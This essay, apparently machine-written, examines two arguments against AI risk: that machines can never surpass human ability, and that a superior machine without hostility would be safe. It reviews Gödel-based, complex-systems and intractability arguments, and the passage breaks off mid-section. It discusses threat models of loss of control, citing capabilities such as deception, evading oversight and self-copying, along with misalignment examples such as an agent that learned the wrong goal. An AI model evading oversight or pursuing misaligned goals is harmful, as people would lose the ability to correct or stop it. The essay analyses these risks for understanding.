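# Whether AI Could Surpass Human Ability, and Whether a Machine Without Hostility Is Safe

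## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine systems that perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as writing text or diagnosing a disease. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued about whether such systems might one day become more capable than their makers and whether that would be dangerous. People often use two claims to dismiss the danger. The ceiling claim is that machines will never surpass human ability. The harmlessness claim is that a machine that surpassed human ability would have no reason to harm anyone.

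The two claims answer an old worry. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the picture from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the machines in the novel never take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a second warning from 1951, in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought that the species should still feel humbled. In both passages, Turing's concern was the machines' superior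 ability alone, and he did not attribute any ill will to them.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea a sharper form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes both the definition and this condition. Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most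 writers now prefer the word superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

### What it would mean to surpass people

Capability, in this debate, is judged by results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. It also lists capabilities that could matter for loss of control, and notes that their definitions assume nothing about consciousness. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is more capable at chess than they are, whether or not it understands the game.

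Whether a machine surpasses people depends on the tasks being compared. Machines have long surpassed people on some single tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, has an understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. For broader ability, they use the standard of the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

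A task at which machines still fail counts against the claim about all tasks, but not against the claim about most tasks. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that include long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying. The distinction matters for safety because a system could excel at all of these and still miscount the objects in a photograph.

The word "could" is also ambiguous. It might mean that no law of nature forbids a machine more able than people, that present methods (mostly training large neural networks on data) can produce one, or that one is likely soon. A sound argument that no physical device can do what a brain does would defeat all three claims. Arguments about methods or dates would defeat fewer. One respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that "The current approach does not lead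 to general AI at all!" Even if this is right, a superior machine remains physically possible, and it could even arrive soon if somebody finds a better approach. Another respondent objected to extending past trends, because the same reasoning about computer chips would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, a scale far below that of any atom. This is a fair objection to predicting a date with confidence, but it gives no reason to think that progress will stop at the human level in particular.

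Shah and colleagues separate the question of whether AI can surpass human ability from the question of when. They see no "fundamental blockers" that limit AI to human-level capability under the current paradigm, broadly interpreted. They are highly uncertain about timing, though they find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. A reader can accept their judgement about limits without accepting their view of the timing.

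To settle whether AI could surpass human ability, the ceiling claim must be that no machine, built by any method, will ever exceed the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporting that claim requires a barrier in physics or mathematics, or a reason to expect that people will always fail to build such a machine or always choose not to. Whether current methods could produce one, and whether it could happen within thirty years, matter a great deal for how urgently anyone should prepare. But a person can answer no to both and still think the ceiling claim is false.

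### Harm with and without ill will

The harmlessness claim is about motives, which are easiest to see in people. Suppose a woman suffers the same broken leg on her way home in each of three cases. In the first, an enemy pushes her down a flight of steps because he wants to hurt her. In the second, she falls into a trench that a builder dug across the footpath. He knew somebody might fall in after dark, but he put up no barrier because barriers cost money. In the third, a driver glances at his phone, runs a red light and hits her, and is horrified.

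An agent is hostile if harming people is one of its final goals, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contrasts final goals with instrumental goals, which have value only because they help achieve something else. Only the enemy is hostile in this sense. The builder is indifferent, meaning he gives no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to the people who use the path. The driver does give weight to other people but fails them through inattention.

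These words apply to machines without assuming that machines feel anything. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. By this definition, even a thermostat has a goal of a sort. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, places the thermostat at one end of a spectrum ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably final disaster). Towards the other end, she imagines a system that seizes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, by upgrading the house, buying research or building a mining empire. Perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. Grace also thinks a machine could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.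 How far along the spectrum future machines will sit is an empirical question. It matters because indifference that is harmless in a thermostat could be dangerous in a system nearer the other end.

The builder's case shows what is wrong with the harmlessness claim as people usually put it. He had no reason to hurt the woman, did not want her to fall, and gained nothing when she did. To reassure anyone, the claim has to be the stronger one that nothing in the machine's goals would lead it to do people serious harm, whether as an end, as a means, or as a side effect to which it gives no weight.

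Some defenders of this claim argue that machines lack the drives that make people fight for dominance. Others expect great intelligence to bring some concern for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took roughly that view of superintelligence in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote: "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Opponents rely on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

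A system is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers or users intended. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote about this problem in 1960. According to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by Critch and Russell, he saw the danger in the difficulty of making "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually prefer. Ordinary training can produce this mismatch. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Without being hostile, it had learned to head for a place instead of the coin the researchers wanted it to pursue.

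Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" more narrowly, for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they call the AI in such cases an "adversary". The label can mislead, because an adversary in this sense need not have harm as its goal. It may only have an "instinctive" bias that it picked up in training, which their sense of "knowingly" covers.

A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause serious harm in the conditions in which it is used, whatever the motive. Bengio and colleagues define the word in nearly the same way and count harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction. A trench in a footpath is unsafe even if the person who dug it meant no harm. Similarly, it takes further argument to show that a machine that means no harm is safe.

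### Losing control

Both claims deny the danger of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Definitions vary in what they require. For Bengio and colleagues, one or more systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus among the definitions it reviews. One of them, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which need not surpass people.

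That last point limits what would follow from the ceiling claim even if it were true. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible. The definition is wide enough to include much that nobody would call a machine takeover. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the narrower observation, which is hard to dispute, that a limited system can be difficult to control if people deploy it at sufficient scale or connect it to highly consequential decisions.

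### What the two claims would settle

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that must be present together for a severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers access and opportunity. The ceiling claim is that no system will ever have superior capabilities, and the harmlessness claim is that the harmful propensity would be absent. Because all three factors are necessary, either claim, if true in its strong form, would remove the danger of losing control to a superior machine that acts on goals of its own. Anyone who argues that this danger is real therefore has to answer both.

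Neither claim covers misuse. The enemy in the example can use a weapon that has no goals. Swoboda and colleagues cite a demonstration by Urbina and others that an AI system designed to find therapeutic molecules could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. That system was neither generally intelligent nor hostile. Making machines obedient may even increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AGI that shares its users' goals would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid increasing that risk.

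Accidents with weaker systems are also possible even if both claims are true. Shah and colleagues give an example similar to the careless driver, in which an AI agent running a power grid does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out. They expect severe harm from such mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard safety engineering work well where there is no adversary. They treat structural risks separately. These arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

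Refuting both claims, on the other hand, establishes less than people sometimes suppose. If the ceiling claim is false, some machine may one day surpass people. If the harmlessness claim is false, some such machine might have goals that lead to serious harm. For this one pathway the probability of catastrophe is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(G | S) × P(F | S and G)

Here S means that people build a superior machine, G that its goals would lead to catastrophic harm, and F that people fail to prevent or stop that harm. Refuting the two claims shows only that P(S) and P(G | S) are greater than zero. If P(S), P(G | S) and P(F | S, G) are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of all three is 1 per cent, and if each is 0.9, it is about 73 per cent. Both sets of invented values are consistent with both claims being false.

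Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the entire pathway, and that anyone who argues that extinction would follow must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They also warn against using a single multiplication for every kind of AI risk, since misuse and organisational failure have different causes.

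Grace reconstructs the usual argument for expecting catastrophe in three steps. Superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed; the outcomes they pursued would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and systems with such goals, in the numbers likely to exist, would be able to take control of the future. One gap she lists in this argument is how closely a machine's values must match a person's. People's values already differ, so rule by a machine whose values differed from a person's by a similar amount would not necessarily be worse for that person than rule by other people. Nobody knows how close the match must be. Someone can reject both the ceiling claim and the harmlessness claim and still expect developers to get close enough.

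## Arguments that no machine could match a human mind

A machine that cannot match people cannot surpass them, so the best support for the ceiling claim would be a proof that there is some human ability machines can never have. Since the claim concerns nearly all cognitive tasks, a large share of those tasks would have to require that ability.

Writers disagree about what would stop a machine from matching a human mind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the theory of computation to sort their arguments. Some writers hold that what people do is uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it however long it ran. Others hold that it is intractable, meaning that a program could do it but would need an impossible amount of time. A third group accepts that a fast and good enough program exists but thinks that no learning method could find it from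 a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy writes about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and finds that a surprising number of the arguments against them are of this third kind. These arguments support the ceiling claim least, because engineers might find the program in some other way.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. The engine, she wrote in a passage that Guerzhoy quotes, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. As an argument for the ceiling claim, her remark becomes:

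1. A machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
2. To surpass people, a machine would have to do things that people do not know how to do.
3. Therefore, no machine can surpass people.

Premise 1 is the weak one. A computer carries out a program that people wrote (or that was written by another program they wrote), but this does not mean those people know how to do whatever the program ends up doing.

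Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which also proposed the Turing test. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and wrongly predicted what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A child can know what a prime number is without knowing the millionth one. Turing also doubted that anyone could be certain their own original work was more than the product of good teaching and familiar general principles.

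His fuller answer was to write a program like a child's mind and educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Within the decade, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote an early example of a program that learns, which improved at draughts with practice until it played better than he did. Samuel had known how to order it to learn without knowing how to play that well himself.

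Samuel may deserve the credit for his program's win, but he still lost the game. Who deserves credit for a result is a separate question from whether a machine can produce it, and only the second bears on whether a machine could match a human mind. Lovelace was describing one particular engine, and Turing thought that the evidence available in her day gave her no reason to expect anything more.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

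The next argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements, so a computer can check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

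He did this by constructing a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". Suppose the system did prove G. The system can handle the arithmetic of its own proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the same as proving that G is false, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which is what G asserts, so G is true.

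The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, concluded that human minds can do something that machines cannot. In outline:

1. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence G that it cannot prove.
2. A machine that does mathematics works according to some formal system of this kind.
3. A human mathematician can see that the machine's G is true.
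4. Therefore, for any machine, the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot.

The problem is in premise 3. The reasoning above shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a related result, Löb's theorem, which it informally describes as saying that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

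Mathematicians have excellent reasons to believe that a simple system, such as ordinary arithmetic, is consistent. But a programmer can build a stronger machine with that belief as an extra axiom, and it will prove G, the original system's Gödel sentence. Lucas replies that the stronger machine has a new G of its own, which the mathematician can also see to be true. She can, as long as she can still tell that the new system is consistent. The important case is a machine whose reasoning is as powerful as her own. To see that its G is true, she would have to establish that reasoning like hers never leads to a contradiction.

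A core objection to Lucas and Penrose, according to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Gottlob Frege, for example, built a system for the foundations of arithmetic on axioms he considered evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

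People also have something like Gödel sentences of their own. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered one for Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Other people can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes from this that they are more intelligent than Lucas.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result with the same kind of self-reference. They call an AI system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It reasons at the human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Their proof uses a short program that queries the AI system about whether this same program will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise, it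 stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false, so the program stops. Users who assume that the system is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. Under these definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at the human level all at once.

In Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, the users' advantage comes from an assumption about the system. A second computer given the same assumption could write out the same few lines, so the proof does not show that people can do something no machine can, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does.

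Premise 2 is doubtful too. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and a machine can follow its program perfectly and still produce contradictory statements, as chatbots regularly do. Turing also discussed the argument from Gödel's theorem in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but remarked that people had only stated, without proof, that the human intellect has none.

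Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not establish the ceiling claim. A machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still be better than any human at designing drugs, arguing lawsuits and proving theorems. Guerzhoy also notes that Penrose allows human cognition to be a computational process in some sense, but one that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can reproduce. If a physical process in the brain has this power, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process.

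### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument from their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and do not appeal to anything non-physical in the mind. They argue that engineers lack an adequate mathematical model, and that faster computers would not supply one.

They contrast logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, with complex systems. A complex system in their sense evolves, depends on its context, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. The argument runs roughly as follows:

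1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, and no mathematical model can adequately capture such behaviour.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence.
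5. Therefore, nobody can build such a machine.

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. If one person rolls a fair die six thousand times, and six thousand people each roll a die once, both averages will be close to 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic if the single-history average doesn't converge, or converges to a value other than E[X]. What an observer sees then depends on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

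Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her original wealth, so her typical growth factor is √0.9, or about 0.95, and over time she loses about 5 per cent a round. If many players each start with £100 and play a hundred rounds, their expected average is about £13,000, because a few win enormous sums, but the median player has about 52 pence.

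#### From non-ergodic behaviour to failure of learning

Machine learning comes in at this point. A learning program looks for a function f that makes few errors on n training examples, each consisting of an input x and a correct output y. It minimises the average error

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

in the hope that the expected error on new cases will also be small. Statistical theory supports this hope when the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment keep producing cases from outside any distribution that engineers have sampled. Excellent results in training then guarantee nothing about results in use, and they conclude that no adequate sample of human intelligence is possible.

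Both halves of this step are open to question. The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to learn, because its rules never change. Anyone who records a few hundred rounds can estimate the two multipliers, work out both averages and decide not to play. So non-ergodic behaviour alone does not prevent learning. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that would make them regular. Their argument then depends entirely on the absence of patterns, and human life is full of patterns. They accept that language models partially model a complex system and capture mostly correct syntax.

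The argument is also weak where it moves from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A young doctor who trains in a city hospital and then moves to a remote village will see patients unlike those she learned from. Nobody can guarantee that she will treat them well, but many such doctors do. Researchers have to measure how well a learning program handles unfamiliar cases. Landgrebe and Smith, who distrust most existing benchmarks, concede that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to exclude leaked answers.

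#### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

An obvious reply to any argument of this kind is that brains are physical objects and computers can simulate physical objects. In its strict form, this reply relies on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system that follows physical laws, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it as precisely as anyone liked, and the simulation could do whatever the brain can do.

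Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they argue, running the simulation would require the brain's Hamiltonian and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody could ever obtain these. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment.

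They are right about the conjecture, and copying a brain particle by particle is so difficult in practice that nobody should expect it. But the last reply is weak. A person is also one history of a non-ergodic system, and she cannot predict her environment with certainty either. A simulation of an able engineer that did only what the engineer could do would already match a human mind, even if it did not follow the life of the person whose brain the programmers copied. Similarly, a weather model drifts from the actual weather after a couple of weeks but still produces realistic weather.

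If Deutsch's principle holds, the simulation argument therefore shows only that physics does not forbid a computer that matches a person. Landgrebe and Smith say they can accept this, because they claim only that people can never obtain the model in practice. The disagreement then depends on whether people need that model to build such a computer.

#### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

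Premise 4 looks like the weakest in the argument. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, examines it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of the book's first edition. He distinguishes simulation, which gets the same results as a person by any method, from emulation, which gets them in the same way, perhaps down to the same steps and data structures. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport answers that most AI researchers are trying to produce the same results, and that a machine need only come within the range of human ability. Since no two brains are alike, it is also unclear whose brain a perfect model would represent.

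Engineers have often reproduced a natural ability without understanding how it works in nature. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom Rapaport quotes, observed that people fly without understanding feathers. Similarly, chess programs beat grandmasters without anyone having modelled a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that chess is a logic system with fixed rules, so success at it is little evidence that machines could master conversation or politics. Protein structure is a harder example for them, because they count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, yet AlphaFold's partial model of proteins is far better than any biologist's mental model.

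The dispute is therefore about how good a partial model has to be. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport points out that human drivers have never had that kind of reliability. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would surpass them at driving, even without a perfect model of traffic. Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith include steam engines among their examples of systems that mathematics cannot fully analyze, yet people have been building them for centuries.

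Rapaport also attacks premise 2. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the same sense that it is impossible to write a program that decides, for every program, whether it will halt. Turing proved this by showing that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He finds many statements that *existing* or *known* mathematics cannot model complex systems, and an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue against hoping for a mathematical revolution. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have made the same argument against calculus. The 2026 essay adds formal definitions of ergodicity but still contains no proof that a better model is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say they remain confident that learning systems could not acquire models that stay reliable as conditions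 change.

#### Whether the argument would rule out people too

People act in the same open, non-ergodic world and learn from a finite past. If cases from outside the training distribution made intelligent behaviour impossible, nobody would behave intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability.

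This is consistent with the rest of their view. They deny that the brain is a computer, so a limit on what computers can model need not limit what brains can do. But they also accept that brains, which are physical objects, cope with non-ergodic surroundings. Coping is therefore physically possible, and they need to explain why no computer could do it. The mismatch between past and future cases cannot be the explanation, because brains face it too. Rapaport asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious, vitalistic ability that machines must lack. He thinks people manage because they act on incomplete models of the world. A creature that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act, and he suggests that a machine may also need to leave most of the world out.

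Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that present methods will never match a human mind. Many of the researchers Rapaport cites doubt that statistical learning alone is enough. He compares their argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which doesn't show that a rocket can't.

### The Ingenia theorem

The most precise impossibility argument comes from cognitive scientists and computer scientists who accept that human cognition may be a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. They reason that if even she cannot succeed, real engineers with messier problems cannot either.

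Her task is to learn human-like behaviour from examples. She receives a whole number K and a way to draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She must find a program A, with a description no longer than K, that with a reasonable probability satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would suit situation s, and n measures the size of the problem. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would suit the situation. If 5 behaviours in 1,000 would suit it, that chance is 0.5 per cent. The margin ε(n) may be small and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, so the claim that nobody can find such a program in a feasible time is a strong one.

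To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, arguing that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem quickly could also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver is given example bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and promised that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true.

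1. No fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. A fast method for learning human-like behaviour from examples would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. (Give it the labelled strings and see whether the program it returns beats chance.)
3. Therefore, no fast method can learn human-like behaviour from examples.

Premise 1 depends on assumptions like P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nearly all computer scientists accept such assumptions, though nobody has proved them.

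In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof fails at premise 2 because D has two meanings. In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour might be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the hardness of that problem would not rule the method out. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Computer scientists have known for decades that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable.

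Guerzhoy compares this to the problem in logic of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The problem is hard in general but easy for formulas in which every clause has only two terms. Showing that the general problem is hard is therefore not enough to show that a particular formula is hard. Similarly, a proof about human behaviour has to use some fact about human behaviour.

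His most telling test replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, which programs have done since 2012. The proof would also show that learning is intractable for an even simpler task, telling whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

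Guerzhoy explains the success on ImageNet by inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some patterns over others. The network that succeeded in 2012 had a structure suited to natural images. The same idea underlies the "no free lunch" theorems. As Brcic and Yampolskiy put it, all learning methods perform equally when every possible problem is equally likely. But real problems have regularities. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, photographs have edges and surfaces, and sentences have grammar, so a method with the right bias can do much better than a blind search. Nobody has proved that a good enough bias for human behaviour exists or that engineers would find it, and Guerzhoy says he has not shown AGI to be achievable.

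Guerzhoy also considers possible repairs to the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that the distributions in question are not wholly arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows strings of nonsense that no person would produce. Another repair would rely on people's ability to carry out algorithms, some of which produce outputs that no learner could predict. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key. But no human onlooker without the key could predict the encrypted text either, so a machine's failure to predict it would not show a lack of intelligence. People also have limited working memory and do most long calculations on paper. If the examples included the written steps, the learning problem might become much easier.

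Guerzhoy's later taxonomy lists his objection as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The theorem does not support the ceiling claim unless someone repairs premise 2.

A successful repair would still leave other ways to build a capable machine. The theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, so a program that learns from its own experiments or by playing against itself does not face Ingenia's problem. In the taxonomy, Guerzhoy raises a broader difficulty for anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, which is that evolution produced it on Earth. If the task is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He allows that the second option is logically possible, since anyone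 who wonders about the event must live on a planet where it happened. This difficulty does not directly affect the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating records of human behaviour.

### The Chinese Room

van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems that people can build in the short run "decoys", which may look like human minds but are not. Many people share that suspicion, and the best-known argument for it is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who cannot read Chinese works alone behind a closed door. Notes in Chinese come in through a slot. He looks up their shapes in an English rulebook, copies out the shapes that the book prescribes, and pushes the result back through the slot. The book is so good that Chinese readers outside take the replies for those of a fluent speaker. He still has no idea what any of it means. A computer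 running a program does only what he does, Searle argued, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right. The most common reply is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese even though the man alone does not. The outcome of this dispute does not affect the claim that machines cannot match human ability, because Searle assumed that the room's replies are as good as a fluent speaker's and denied only that the room understands what it is doing. If a note asks for the flaw in a contract, for example, a good reply has to identify the flaw.

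It is easy to confuse whether a machine understands with whether it can match human ability. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) draws on both the Chinese Room and the Gödel argument to claim that present neural networks cannot lead to AGI at any scale, because their structure is insufficient for "genuine understanding". Some tasks may be impossible without understanding. If so, machines without it will fail at those tasks, and a critic can point to the failures. Searle's Chinese Room gives no examples of such failures, because the room in his story never fails. Rapaport, who agrees that systems like ChatGPT do not really understand, remarks that a machine unable to understand a pun might still rule the world.

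Searle denied that a machine could think merely by running the right program, but he did not rule out thinking machines. Rapaport quotes him as saying that our bodies, including our brains, are machines.

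## Whether human ability is a ceiling for machines

Some people accept that a machine could match a human mind but doubt that it could ever do better. Their usual reason is that AI systems learn from what people have written and done:

1. A system that learns by imitating people can perform no better than the people it imitates.
2. AI systems learn only by imitating people.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot surpass people.

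Premise 1 can fail when a system imitates many people at once. The premise sounds obvious because a copy is rarely better than the original.

### How an imitator can outdo its teachers

Suppose three judges independently decide whether a defendant is guilty, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any one judge. This works only because the judges make different mistakes. If all three learned the same falsehood at law school, voting will not correct it.

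A program can take a similar vote. Suppose that 40 per cent of chess players would choose a good move in some position, while 30 per cent would make one blunder and 30 per cent another. A program trained to predict their moves gives the three options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it will blunder as often as the players do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a perfect imitator of this kind never outperforms the best of its teachers, provided that each teacher is equally likely to supply any example. This is because its score is an average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest.

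But the program can also favour the most popular move. Programmers control this with a setting, the temperature τ, which turns each probability pᵢ into

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

The probability of the good move stays at 40 per cent at τ = 1 and rises to about 90 per cent at τ = 0.1.

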